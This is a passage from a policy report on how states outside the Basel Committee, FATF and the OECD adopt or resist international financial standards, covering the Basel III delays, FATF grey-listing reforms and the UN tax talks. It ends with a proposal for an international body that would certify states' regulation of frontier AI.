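| Capital rules for market risk | Basel II | 38 |
| Banks' internal models, for at least one type of risk | Basel II | 19 |
| Stricter definition of capital | Basel III | 34 |
| Capital conservation buffer (the extra 2.5%) | Basel III | 24 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Basel III | 21 |
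| Countercyclical buffer (extra capital in a lending boom) | Basel III | 16 |
| Rules for nationally important banks | Basel III | 15 |
| Leverage ratio | Basel III | 13 |
| Capital for the risk that a trading partner defaults | Basel III | 10 |
| Rules for globally important banks | Basel III | 1 |

Some of these gaps matter little. Only Liechtenstein had adopted the rules for globally important banks, but hardly any state outside the committee has such a bank. A state with no frontier AI developers would similarly lose little by omitting a rule on published safety frameworks.

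Other gaps weaken the parts that a state does adopt. The committee designed Basel II's three pillars, capital, supervision and disclosure, to reinforce one another, but twelve jurisdictions adopted only the capital rules. Regulators were more careful about letting banks use internal models. A supervisor who permits a model must be able to test it and withdraw permission if it proves inadequate, so several experts recommend adopting the supervision pillar first. Of the 19 jurisdictions that allowed models, only Bahrain and Peru had not done so.

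Regulators reported these figures themselves. Spot checks of national laws suggest that their answers are generally accurate, but regulators who have adopted something are probably more likely to respond, so the true level of adoption may be lower. The figures also stop in 2015, when parts of Basel III were only a year or two old, and they cover rules on the books rather than how banks and supervisors apply them. Researchers have found that Basel adoption can be paper compliance too, even among the committee's own members.

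### Why outside states leave parts out

There is only weak evidence that the cost to banks explains outside states' decisions about adopting the Basel rules. Banks in many developing countries already hold far more capital than Basel requires, partly because they work in volatile economies and partly because their own regulators require it. More than a third of African regulators set higher capital requirements than Basel II or III. In a 2011 World Bank survey of regulators outside the committee, only 15% reported that Basel II had significantly changed how much capital banks held. Outside states also adopt the capital rules more often than other parts of Basel, which would be surprising if those rules were the most costly for banks.

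The Basel rules have become more complex, which makes them harder for supervisors to apply. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600. Even the simpler way of measuring credit risk in Basel II gives supervisors new work, since they must decide which rating agencies to trust and check that banks use the ratings properly. In a survey by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, supervisors in emerging and developing countries named a shortage of skilled staff as the main obstacle to implementing Basel II and III. Middle-income countries such as Mauritius, Botswana and Namibia have the same shortage.

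Many countries also lack the institutions that the rules depend on. Without a local rating agency, the $200 million of company loans in the earlier example would keep their full weight and the bank's ratio would stay at 9.2%. The regulator would have a much longer rulebook but nearly the same result as under Basel I. Public disclosure puts little pressure on a bank whose shares nobody trades, and a rule about trading partners changes little where banks hold few derivatives.

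The rules can also fail to address the main danger in low-income countries, where banking crises often start with a shock from abroad. Much of Basel III deals instead with complicated financial products and dense links between banks. The countercyclical buffer depends on spotting a credit bubble early, which is difficult in a fast-changing economy. Critics argue that one of the liquidity rules could discourage long-term lending in countries where companies have few other places to borrow.

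Domestic politics also affects adoption. The Basel standards assume that regulators are independent of banks and that markets decide who gets credit. A government that directs loans to favoured industries has reason to resist the standards, as do the firms that receive those loans. In China, powerful factions that benefited from such lending opposed Basel I, and adoption began in earnest only after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s.

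### What outside states hope to gain

Countries often adopt Basel rules that fit them poorly, and for those whose banks want to expand abroad, a large part of the reason is market access. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can license a foreign bank only if authorities in its home country supervise it comprehensively, and European Union members can restrict banks from countries whose rules fall short of the Union's own. In the 2000s, American and European officials used Basel as their common reference for these judgments. Fear of exclusion drove Taiwan and South Korea to adopt Basel I. A bank whose home country falls short may still be able to enter by setting up a separate local company, but this costs more than opening a branch and makes it harder to move money within the banking group.

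Foreign banks that enter a country create a different incentive. A bank that works under two rulebooks has to keep two sets of reports, so it would like the host country to use the rules it already follows at home. It may also gain an advantage over local rivals that struggle to comply. Large regional banks in South East Asia have publicly urged other regulators to follow Malaysia in adopting Basel, and Nigerian banks have lobbied for stronger rules in the West African countries where they operate. Regulators benefit too. Officials in Vietnam wanted Basel II as the country opened to foreign banks, because it gave them a "common language" with those banks' home supervisors.

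Investors use the standards as a rough sign that a distant bank is well supervised, because they cannot see how healthy it is. Islamic banks, which do not charge interest in the usual way and can seem unfamiliar to outside investors, have used the Basel standards to reassure them. Rating agencies encourage this by treating compliance with the latest rules as good for a bank's creditworthiness.

Supervisors also follow one another. They meet in regional networks, such as the forum for South East Asia, New Zealand and Australia, and compare their experience of implementing the rules. Some of this is learning, but supervisors often can't tell whether a rule has worked elsewhere, and an official who follows international best practice is harder to blame when a bank fails. Adoption can also strengthen regulators at home. Chinese regulators supported Basel II as a way to gain independence from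 politicians, because it requires a supervisor with real powers. Vreeland similarly argues that some governments take IMF loans to get reforms they already wanted.

The IMF has been inconsistent in its advice on Basel II. It and the World Bank routinely recommend Basel I and a short set of general principles for supervision, but they are more cautious about the later accords. Belize reported that it was not implementing Basel II because the IMF had directly advised against it. In francophone West Africa, the IMF pressed strongly for Basel II, although the region's banking commission lacked the power to make banks correct violations. Neither Belize nor francophone West Africa had taken any steps towards Basel II by 2015.

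### Do connected countries copy each other?

Jones and Zeitz (2019) argue that a state's adoption of Basel II depends more on which countries it is connected to than on how open its economy is. Their study relies on comparisons like the one between Colombia and Madagascar, which each had six foreign-owned banks in 2008. Colombia's had parent banks in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, which had all made considerable progress with Basel II. Madagascar's had parent banks in France, Mauritius and Mali, and the latter two countries had adopted much less of it. Colombia had adopted six of Basel II's ten components, and Madagascar had adopted one.

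They looked at four kinds of connection: foreign banks operating in a country, the country's own banks operating abroad, shared membership in supervisors' networks, and competition for capital. Two countries counted as competitors for capital if they had the same credit rating, since investors tend to compare places with similar risks. For each connection, they calculated the average number of Basel II components that the connected countries had adopted a year earlier. They then estimated how closely a country's own adoption followed that average:

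own adoption = constant + r × (average adoption of connected countries) + domestic conditions

Because the value is an average, it does not depend on the number of connections. A country connected to five others with two components each gets a 2, and a country connected to a single state with all ten gets a 10. The domestic conditions included the size of the financial system, corruption and any recent IMF agreement. The table gives the estimates of r when the calculation includes all the connections together.

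| Connection | 2008, 96 countries | 2013, 65 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Own banks operating abroad | 0.57 | No clear effect |
| Shared supervisory networks | 1.09 | No clear effect |
| Competition for capital | No clear effect | 0.28 |
| Foreign banks coming in | No clear effect | Positive, just short of significance |

In 2008, countries whose banks operated in places that had adopted one more component of the Basel rules, on average, had themselves adopted 0.57 more. Trade links had no clear effect, which suggests that the pattern is related to banking specifically, not just to close economic ties.

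By 2013, Brazil, China, South Korea and other large economies had joined the committee, leaving mostly countries with fewer banks abroad in the sample. Among those that remained, only competition for capital had a clear effect on adoption. This result is more useful for understanding outside states today, most of which resemble the smaller economies in the 2013 sample.

The evidence supports the idea of copying but doesn't prove it. Countries with the same credit rating often have similar institutions, so they could adopt similar rules without copying each other. The network estimate for 2008 is also suspiciously large. Taken literally, it means that regulators adjust by slightly more than the full difference between themselves and their peers, so some of it probably reflects conditions that peers share. When Jones and Zeitz used a different statistical method as a check, they still found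 the network effect but no longer found an effect of having banks abroad. They attribute this to the countries that the method forced them to include or leave out.

Domestic conditions mattered about as much as foreign connections. Countries with larger financial systems, less corruption and a few dominant banks adopted more of the rules. This fits the idea that big banks favour the rules and that capable regulators can implement them.

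### Ghana and Ethiopia

In 2015, Ghana was one of ten jurisdictions that reported having taken no steps towards Basel II. Within a few years it was implementing the accord. A leading Ghanaian banker explained that Nigeria and other African markets were changing their laws to meet international norms, and "we need to ensure that we are not left behind". The banker was concerned about attracting and keeping capital, and Jones and Zeitz found the same connection between capital and adoption among smaller economies in 2013. Competition from Nigeria would have been a reason to adopt Basel II whether or not it suited Ghana's banks.

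Ethiopia stayed on Basel I because its authorities had too few staff and too little money to supervise anything more elaborate, according to research that Jones and Zeitz (2017) cite. Keeping Basel I can also be a reasonable choice. It was designed for fairly simple banking systems, experts still praise it, and it is the version that the IMF and the World Bank recommend to every country. A regulator with a small staff may protect depositors better by properly enforcing 30 pages of rules than by adopting 300 pages that it cannot enforce.

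### How voluntary is it?

Nobody threatened Ghana or Ethiopia over Basel rules. Jones and Zeitz find little evidence that powerful states have forced financial standards on weaker ones, except for FATF's. By Simmons and colleagues' demanding test for coercion, most Basel adoption is therefore voluntary.

The choice is still not entirely free, because the consequences of refusing depend on the states that wrote the rules and the markets where those rules are trusted. Taiwan and South Korea could have kept their own rules in the 1990s, but they believed their banks might then lose access to the largest financial centres, and no other market could have replaced New York or London. This is close to what Simmons and colleagues call soft coercion. Ghana faced milder pressure, since capital it lost to Nigeria might later return. Ethiopia was willing to forgo any reputational benefit from Basel II.

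States with a say in the rules also feel pressure to follow them. India has belonged to the committee since it expanded, yet in 2015 an executive director of its central bank warned that any departure from the international rules would damage the country's reputation and leave its banks "at a disadvantage in global competition". A small state outside the committee is in a weaker position than India, and it cannot change the rules on which its reputation depends. This exclusion is one of the main complaints of developing states.

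Investors can easily find out whether a country has adopted a Basel rule, but it is much harder for them to learn whether supervisors enforce it. A government that wants only the reputation for following the rule therefore has a reason to adopt it without enforcing it. Similarly, outsiders could easily see that a country's law requires outside audits of frontier AI, but would find it much harder to judge the quality of those audits.

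### Tailored rules and the price of looking different

There is a strong case for adapting Basel to local conditions. The committee wrote its standards for banks that operate internationally, and a savings bank that takes deposits and lends to shopkeepers has little in common with them. A simple limit on loans as a share of deposits may protect it better than a liquidity formula that its supervisor cannot calibrate. The World Bank has found that some small and low-income countries did not properly consider the options the committee allows and ended up with rules too complex for their financial systems. In countries where banks have serious problems accounting for bad loans, work on capital formulas can also take staff away from fixing those more urgent problems.

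States on the committee use the same argument at home. FindKnowDo's *Fed's Bowman Outlines Four Principles for Improving Bank Regulation and Supervision* summarizes a speech by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. It lists as one of her principles that applying rules for complex firms to simple ones "adds burden without benefit". Her point was about individual firms, but it applies equally to a country where nearly all the banks are simple.

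Foreigners may not take the trouble to understand Basel rules that a state has tailored to its own needs. The rating agency Fitch wrote that Colombia, by failing to align fully with Basel III, trailed peers with "more conservative and globally accepted capital standards". Colombia drew this criticism even though it had been one of the keener adopters of Basel II. Even rich states that helped write the rules face this suspicion. Jones and Zeitz observe that the European Union and the United States have come to distrust each other's modifications of Basel III.

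The strength of this objection depends on the bank. It is serious for a bank that borrows from foreign investors or wants a branch in London, because people abroad will compare its rules with those of its competitors. A rural lender that no foreigner will examine has hardly any foreign trust to lose. A regulator can therefore apply the full rules to international banks and simpler ones to the rest, as India and the United States do. Basel II also includes a simplified method for credit risk that is close to Basel I and that the committee designed for developing countries. A country that uses this method can adapt the rules and still follow Basel II.

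A two-tier system still needs supervisors who can oversee the upper tier, and banks in that tier may push to use internal models that lower their capital requirements. But it avoids the worst outcome, in which a regulator adopts the whole rulebook to impress investors and then lacks the staff to enforce any of it.

### An author state that is late

The committee's members agreed to put the final parts of Basel III into force from 1 January 2023, with five years to phase in some elements. The United States has still not done so. Its regulators' first proposal, in 2023, would have raised affected banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). A softer version in 2024 would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*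 (2026) notes that the 2023 plan differed significantly from the agreed international text and failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it.

American regulators proposed rules again on 19 March 2026. The new plan would apply mainly to the largest banks and, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), would slightly lower the total capital in the banking system. It set no compliance date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, warned that this would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get the resources to begin work. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reported that Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Federal Reserve should vote on the final rules before the end of the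 year. If it does, the United States will have adopted the rules almost four years after the agreed date, and its banks will start applying them even later.

Other members have not waited. The Basel Committee found that in the year to September 2025, the final standards took effect in more than 40% of the 27 members it counted. By then, the new rules on credit and operational risk were in force in around 80% of them, but the rules on market risk, which cover banks' trading, were in force in only about 40%. The market risk rules may be behind because trading banks compete directly across borders, so a country that adopts them first puts its own banks at a disadvantage. In May 2025 the committee's governing body, which includes the Americans, unanimously reaffirmed that members should implement Basel III in full and as soon as possible.

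Outside states made no such promise, so the American example could affect them more. The 2008 results allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose that a country's banks operate in four foreign markets, three of which have adopted eight components of an accord while the fourth, the United States, has adopted none. The average is 6 instead of the 8 it would be if the United States had kept up. At 0.57 components for each one-component drop in the average, the country would adopt about one component fewer. This estimate comes from Basel II, and the effect had disappeared among the smaller economies of 2013, so it is probably an upper limit for most outside states. A country with no banks in the United States would not be affected by the delay through this connection.

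Delay also reduces the benefits of adoption. An outside state that adopts Basel III partly to get its banks into the American market gains little until American officials settle their own version. Jones and Zeitz find that since the financial crisis, European and American regulators have relied less on Basel as a sign of good foreign regulation. If the states that wrote the standard stop treating it as proof of quality, outside states have less reason to adopt it.

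Waiting can turn out to be the better policy. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would abolish the "advanced approaches", under which large American banks use their own models to calculate capital for credit and operational risk. Most outside states never allowed such models. A regulator that kept to the simple method would have nothing to undo, and would not have spent years training staff to check models that the United States, the largest author state, now proposes to abandon. Methods for testing frontier AI are much less settled than methods for measuring credit risk, so an outside state has even more reason to wait before adopting the most elaborate parts of an early AI standard.

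## What developing states object to in international financial rules

When FATF grey-lists a country, its finance minister may complain that nobody consulted the country about the rules, that richer states break the same rules and stay off the list, and that the country cannot afford the reforms. Politicians often combine these complaints, but each calls for a different remedy. A seat at FATF would give the country a say in the rules, listing rich offenders too would make enforcement more even-handed, and a grant for inspectors would lower the country's costs.

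The evidence is patchy, and most of it concerns FATF, which puts more pressure on outside states than the Basel Committee does. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, notes that FATF holds many meetings in private and rarely publishes detailed records of them. When poorer governments speak publicly about FATF, they mostly talk about being listed themselves, not about how members write the rules.

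### No say in the rules

The complaint about voice rests on the principle that a state should have a part in making any rule it cannot refuse without serious harm. It also rests on the factual claim that many states would suffer such harm if they refused international financial rules, and had no part in writing them. If both are right, the rules lack those states' consent, even if their content is sensible.

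The membership figures support the factual claim. FATF lists 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council are also members. A candidate must be "strategically important", which depends on factors such as the size of its population, economy and banking sector, so the poorest states are very unlikely to qualify. None of the 21 jurisdictions on the two lists at the end of October 2026 was itself a member, although Kuwait belongs to the Gulf council.

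| | FATF | Basel Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations | 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions |
| African member states | South Africa | South Africa |
| How members decide | By consensus | By consensus |
| How outsiders take part | Nine regional bodies attend meetings; public consultations | A consultative group; public consultations |
| Pressure on outsiders | Evaluations and public lists | Indirect, from investors and foreign regulators |

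FATF decides by consensus, so in practice any member can veto a decision, while states outside the group cannot. The Basel Committee gives outsiders even less of a voice, but it also has less power over them. Ethiopia, for example, could stay on Basel I without facing any official process. By the principle above, the complaint is therefore more serious against FATF than against the Basel Committee.

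The complaint about representation is stronger when measured by number of states than by population. FATF's members include China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and the United States, and well over half of the world's population lives in member countries. The people without representation live mostly in small or poor states, whose banking systems differ most from those FATF designed its rules for. FATF acknowledged this in 2008, writing in guidance that its standards "presume a level of formality in the economy".

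FATF responds that countries outside it have a voice through the nine regional bodies. These bodies attend the plenary as associate members, join working groups and see FATF's documents. FATF says in its principles that it depends on their input as much as on its members', but only members adopt standards. U4 cites research by Moraes, who finds that the regional bodies spend a disproportionate share of their effort on monitoring compliance and comparatively little on shaping the rules.

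Developing states have some influence over what FATF's network studies. When Namibia's representative raised poaching, the regional body for eastern and southern Africa investigated how wildlife traffickers launder their profits. This influence is useful, but it doesn't extend to what the forty recommendations require. Progress towards giving the regional bodies a greater role has also been slow. Mexico called for their greater participation when it held FATF's presidency in 2010–11. In June 2024, just before Mexico took over again, FATF (2024) and the heads of these bodies named the same aim as a priority for the coming year.

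Defenders of small groups reply that such groups decide faster and write stronger rules. FATF published its first forty recommendations within about a year of its founding, which would have been hard with 200 governments negotiating. Stephenson, whom U4 cites, warns that an equal vote for every jurisdiction could weaken the standards.

A rule made quickly still has to work in the states that adopt it. The UN's Office of the Special Adviser on Africa found that some governments rushed laws through under threat of sanctions, then retreated because they lacked the money, skills or political will to apply them. States outside FATF might have warned it about this beforehand. In 2021 FACTI, a UN panel on illicit finance, suggested a compromise in which groups of countries would share a representative, as most countries do on the IMF's board. FATF's plenary could then stay small enough to negotiate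 and still include someone who answers to Malawi or Nepal.

### The same rules, applied unequally

A state with a full vote could still object if others broke the rules without consequence. FATF justifies its lists by the danger that weak controls pose to the international financial system. That danger depends on both how weak a country's controls are and how much illicit money passes through it. Large amounts pass through the big financial centres, which are mostly in rich states, but the lists consist mainly of poorer states. Critics conclude that FATF is not listing the countries that pose the greatest danger.

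Nobody knows how much dirty money there is, but the available estimates support the critics. Al-Jarani, in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win*, cites an American government estimate that $300 billion a year is laundered in the United States. In 2014 the US Treasury seized just over $800 million in criminal proceeds, about 27 cents of every $100 laundered. Britain confiscated 26 pence of every £100 in 2012–13. Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then FATF's president, estimated the world total at $2 trillion in a 2025 article for IFC Review. The American and world estimates come from different years and methods, but taken at face value they would mean that about a seventh of the world's illicit money passes through the United States, one of the states that wrote the rules.

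FATF's own experts have now criticised the United States, which they visited in March 2026. They wrote their evaluation (FATF, 2026) jointly with the regional bodies for Asia and the Pacific and for the Caribbean. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reports that they found the country falling short in combating money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) highlights that authorities often cannot see who really owns a company and that professionals outside the financial sector are not properly regulated. FATF has long worried about such professionals, who include lawyers, accountants and estate agents, because they can set up companies or buy property for criminals.

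*FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the United States received a Low grade, the worst available, for ownership transparency. FATF placed the country in enhanced follow-up, which means closer monitoring than usual but not a public listing. Pycraft adds that a separate request within the American government would let officials dispose of ownership reports that companies have already filed.

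A single Low grade does not lead to a listing. U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* sets out the thresholds from the previous round of evaluations. FATF could review a country for listing if its laws fell short on 20 of the forty recommendations, or on three of six key ones. Poor results in practice could also trigger a review, but only if the country was graded Low on six of the eleven results, or Low or Moderate on nine, including at least two Lows. A rich state with many competent agencies can therefore stay off the list despite a severe fault in one area, whereas a poor state with few trained staff tends to have moderate faults everywhere.

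The best defence of the lists is that they measure how good a country's controls are overall, and large flows of dirty money do not prove that controls are worse than elsewhere. FATF has also listed its own members, including Türkiye, which left the grey list in June 2024, and South Africa, which left in October 2025. However, it has never grey-listed a G7 state, and a test that counts faults without weighing the amount of money involved will favour large financial centres even if every evaluator is honest.

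Vanuatu shows how differently states can be treated. A regional evaluation found serious faults there in 2015, and FATF put it on the grey list. American and Australian banks closed accounts, and Vanuatu's parliament quickly changed the law. One commentator whom U4 cites claims that local banks and exporters then faced tighter rules than those in Australia or Canada. FATF took Vanuatu off its list, but the European Commission kept it on a separate one, which the commentator blames on European dislike of Vanuatu's zero-tax policy. FATF cannot control the European list, but that made little difference to Vanuatu, which still faced outside demands after meeting FATF's.

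### Costs for those who caused least

Even if poor states had votes and every rich offender were listed, they could still find their share of the costs unfair. This complaint assumes that the costs of a common problem should fall on those who caused it or can best afford it. Small, poor economies launder little of the world's money and have the least to spend, so by either standard they should pay a small share. But the evidence suggests that they pay heavily for their size.

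In the same 2017 essay, Al-Jarani reports research on Vanuatu, Barbados and Mauritius between 2002 and 2005. Running controls on money laundering cost $1.6 million a year in Vanuatu, about 0.4% of its GDP, and $11.4 million in Barbados. The essay puts the cost to American and European financial institutions at $4 billion to $5 billion a year, or 0.03% of American GDP. On these figures, the burden on Vanuatu was more than ten times heavier as a share of GDP, although the two estimates do not measure quite the same things and both are old. At the time, the IMF was spending about $200,000 a year per country to help some thirty countries, an eighth of what the controls cost in Vanuatu.

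Getting off FATF's list takes up officials' time. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours they spend on it, but U4 describes the work. Countries typically need two to five years. Uganda passed or amended at least four laws on money laundering and terrorism between 2015 and 2017, issued new regulations and built up a financial intelligence unit. It left the list in November 2017 but was back on it by February 2020, because an evaluation had rated it non-compliant on 21 of the forty recommendations. Senegal struggled because it lacked the money and technical staff to train financial firms, and because most people there pay in cash. South Africa, far richer than either, set aside about $740 million for agencies that fight financial crime. In a ministry with a few dozen qualified lawyers and accountants, the people who answer FATF's questions are often the ones who would otherwise collect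 taxes or supervise banks.

One objection is that the rules lead banks to close accounts to avoid the trouble of checking them, which the industry calls "de-risking". The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, with larger losses in countries that had weak controls. Australia's Westpac closed the accounts of companies that sent money to Somalia, where many families depend on relatives abroad. Fear of breaking the rules has also reduced grants to charities working there. After FATF blacklisted Myanmar in 2022, commentators expected foreign charities to cut their funding for local groups and Burmese people abroad to have trouble opening bank accounts. They expected little harm to the military government.

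FATF did not order any of this, and its grey-list statements expressly discourage cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks also leave because small markets earn them little, or because they fear American sanctions. But Al-Jarani points out that American law penalises a bank heavily for failing to report a suspicious payment and not at all for reporting too many, an incentive that FATF's statements do not remove. It is not worth it for a bank to keep an account that earns $5,000 a year if the account carries even a small risk of a large fine.

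Closing accounts can also defeat the purpose of the rules. Al-Jarani cites a US Treasury report on how terrorist funds moved before and after 2007. The share that went through banks fell from 30% to 8%, while the share carried as cash rose from 22% to 37% and the share sent through money-transfer businesses rose from 5% to 30%. If bank controls caused the shift, they pushed the money into channels that investigators find harder to follow.

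In its statement on listing reforms, FATF (2024) replies that poor states gain the most from a clean financial system, because corruption, tax evasion and organised crime divert billions of dollars a year from schools and hospitals, and this hurts the least developed countries most. De Anda Madrazo adds that countries leave the grey list better able to catch criminals and more attractive to investors, and that 29 had left in the previous five years.

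This argument has some merit, since a corrupt minister's victims are mostly in his own country. But a country leaves the list by completing its action plan, which doesn't prove that it has less crime. Sharman found that the costs in Vanuatu, Barbados and Mauritius far outweighed the benefits. The benefit of reform in a poor state also depends on enforcement in rich ones. If the minister hides stolen money in an anonymous American company, better inspectors at home may discover the theft but still be unable to recover anything.

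### What FATF changed in 2024 and 2025

By early 2025, more than a third of the countries that the UN classes as least developed had been on the grey list at some point. FATF members had approved new criteria for choosing which countries to review in June 2024, and FATF published the details that October. A country that performs badly in its evaluation now has priority for review if it meets at least one of these conditions:

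- it is a member of FATF;
- the World Bank classes it as high-income, unless it has two or fewer banks;
- its financial sector has assets above $10 billion, measured by broad money (roughly, the cash and bank deposits in the country).

The old threshold for financial assets was $5 billion. FATF does not prioritize a least developed country for review unless it agrees that the country poses a significant risk. If FATF reviews the country, it may give it two years instead of one to make progress before a possible listing. FATF expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round.

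These criteria largely address the complaint about costs for the poorest states by generally keeping those states off the list. They also address part of the complaint about unequal application, because membership now makes a state more likely to face review. But the thresholds for poor performance still apply first, so a member with only one serious fault may never reach the stage where its membership is considered.

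The relief also applies only to the new round, so it did not help the six least developed countries on the grey list at the end of October 2026, including Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen. Kenya gets no relief because it is not a least developed country and its financial sector is well above $10 billion. The longer observation period lasts two years, so nobody will know before about 2028 whether listings will halve as forecast.

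The second reform changed the standards themselves. In February 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 140 responses, FATF replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout its recommendations, and defined a proportionate measure as one that matches the level of risk and reduces it effectively. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. Supervisors must consider how banks already limit their risks, to avoid pushing banks into excessive checks. FATF also stopped treating remote dealings with a customer as an example of high risk if the bank has taken suitable precautions. The changes are meant to reach the roughly 1.4 billion people who have no bank account.

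This change could matter more than the listing criteria to a market trader in Kampala who has no passport or utility bill. A Ugandan bank could offer the trader a basic account with a low payment limit and ask for less paperwork, and its supervisor would have less reason to object. The change is less likely to persuade a correspondent bank in New York to return. FATF can require American supervisors to discourage overcompliance, but it cannot make a small account profitable for the bank or remove the fines it fears.

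Neither reform gives outsiders a vote. FATF invited the Cayman Islands and Senegal to its October 2024 plenary as guests, who could speak but not decide. The new criteria give members another decision to make, which is whether a least developed country is risky enough to review. FATF has eased some burdens and made its lists somewhat fairer without changing who decides. This is probably the usual pattern, because members lose nothing by granting relief, while each new vote dilutes their own.

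### From the tax-haven list to the Inclusive Framework

Excluded states have resisted longest on tax. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich states, warned in a 1998 report that low-tax centres were eroding other countries' revenue. In June 2000, the same month as FATF's first list, the OECD named 35 tax havens. Most were small islands, including Barbados and Vanuatu, and none was a member. The OECD gave them about a year to promise reform or face joint "defensive measures".

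The havens raised all three complaints. The OECD had written the criteria without them. Switzerland and Luxembourg, both OECD members, had declined to endorse the 1998 report and kept their bank secrecy, yet neither was on the list. Finance was also one of the few industries available to islands with little land and few exports. Barbados led the resistance, with support from the Commonwealth, the association of mostly former British colonies. The havens' most effective demand was for a "level playing field", meaning that they would accept no duty that OECD members had not accepted too.

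The decisive help for the tax havens came from the United States, itself an OECD member. In May 2001 its Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, said that it would not support efforts to dictate other countries' tax rates. The OECD then narrowed its demands to openness and the exchange of tax information, and agreed not to punish havens before it punished members with the same faults. Because they now had much less to concede, most of the 35 havens made the required promises. Seven still refused in 2002, and the OECD removed the last of them from its list of uncooperative havens in 2009.

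In 2016 the OECD opened its talks to outsiders through the Inclusive Framework, a forum on taxing multinational companies that any interested jurisdiction could join "on an equal footing". Those that joined had to apply minimum standards that OECD and G20 states had already settled, so they had an equal say only in later decisions. According to IBFD, a tax research organisation, more than 145 jurisdictions backed the package on the global minimum tax that the OECD announced in January 2026. Kenya and Nigeria, though members, had refused to join the forum's 2021 deal on taxing large multinationals.

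### The move to the UN

In December 2022 Nigeria, on behalf of the African Group, put forward a UN resolution that opened the way to a UN tax convention (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025*, 2025). Every UN member has a vote, and developing states are in the majority. A year after Nigeria's resolution, a UN committee voted 125 to 48 to start work towards a convention, with the United States, Britain and the EU's members among the opponents.

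*Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius, 2026) explains that African governments mainly want multinationals to pay tax where they do business. UN negotiators are drafting a framework convention on tax and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes. According to the United Nations, they have nine sessions over three years and must deliver final texts to the General Assembly in 2027. The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026, two weeks after the draft convention was revised, and runs until 10 December (Center for Economic and Social Rights, *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*). The United States, home to many of the companies concerned, withdrew from the talks in February 2025.

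Moving the negotiations to the UN has changed what each side has to argue for. At the August session in New York, OECD countries wanted the convention to recognise existing agreements on sharing tax information. Kenya answered that those agreements do not meet the UN's mandate for inclusive cooperation, because many UN members had no part in writing them. The official leading work on the services protocol reminded delegates that they can decide by majority if they fail to reach consensus. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that some Europeans responded by asking for the right to choose which provisions would apply to their existing treaties.

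The argument continued during the first week in Nairobi, according to running notes from the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group (*UN tax convention*, 2025). Norway, Britain and Germany said an existing agreement already covers administrative help between tax authorities. Kenya wanted the older standards to conform to the new convention. Ireland, speaking for all 27 EU states, insisted that states should have to change their existing commitments only if they expressly agreed to.

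States' positions on harmful tax practices have partly reversed since 2000. The current draft would not require any state to end such practices or to avoid starting new ones. Zambia, for the African Group, proposed that states should "adopt" measures against them instead of only exploring them, and Switzerland, Belgium, Spain, Austria and Mexico opposed the change. The outsiders in 2000 were small havens that wanted to be left alone, but many of the outsiders today are larger economies that lose revenue to havens. So excluded states may agree that the forum is unfair but disagree about what a fair one should decide.

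So far the UN has given developing states more control over procedure than over results. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) describes the August round of UN tax talks as an important procedural gain without a breakthrough on substance. A majority can adopt a convention on taxing multinationals, but it cannot make the United States or Germany ratify it, and the convention would be much less useful without the countries where multinationals have their headquarters. If African states accept enough exceptions to keep European countries in, they may end up with rules close to the ones they wanted to replace.

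A rival forum works best for states that have something the rule-writing states need. An African government can tax a foreign company's local sales whether or not the OECD approves, so multinationals and their home governments have a reason to prefer a common rule. Grey-listed states have no comparable leverage over FATF, because their banks need dollar accounts far more than New York banks need their business. States outside the frontier AI standards differ in the same way. The Emirates can offer power, capital and sites for data centres, so taking these to a rival group would matter to other governments. Malawi could vote in such a group, but its departure would have almost no effect on the states that wrote the standards.

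## Proposals for a FATF for AI and for trade limits on uncertified states

FATF's standards spread far beyond its members without a treaty, and several researchers and one former FATF official have proposed a similar arrangement for AI. The most detailed plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify states that regulate frontier AI properly. Certified states would restrict their AI trade with uncertified ones. The plan excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, because arms control usually takes much longer to negotiate.

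### Certifying states instead of companies

Under this plan, a careful developer in a badly regulated country could not get a certificate of its own. Its government would first have to pass rules that meet the international standard and show that it can enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to judge governments partly by results, as FATF does with its eleven tests of effectiveness.

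National regulators would deal with the companies, because they can react to a violation faster than an international body and are less likely to leak secrets to foreign rivals. Anyone who inspects a frontier model closely may learn how its developer trained it. Some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to pick up technical secrets, and governments with leading AI companies would fear the same.

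The IAIO would write its standards together with regulators and companies. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each state would have to license:

- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, whose developers would submit their plans and a risk assessment in advance;
- companies that use large amounts of computing power for training, which would have to show good security and a record of following the rules;
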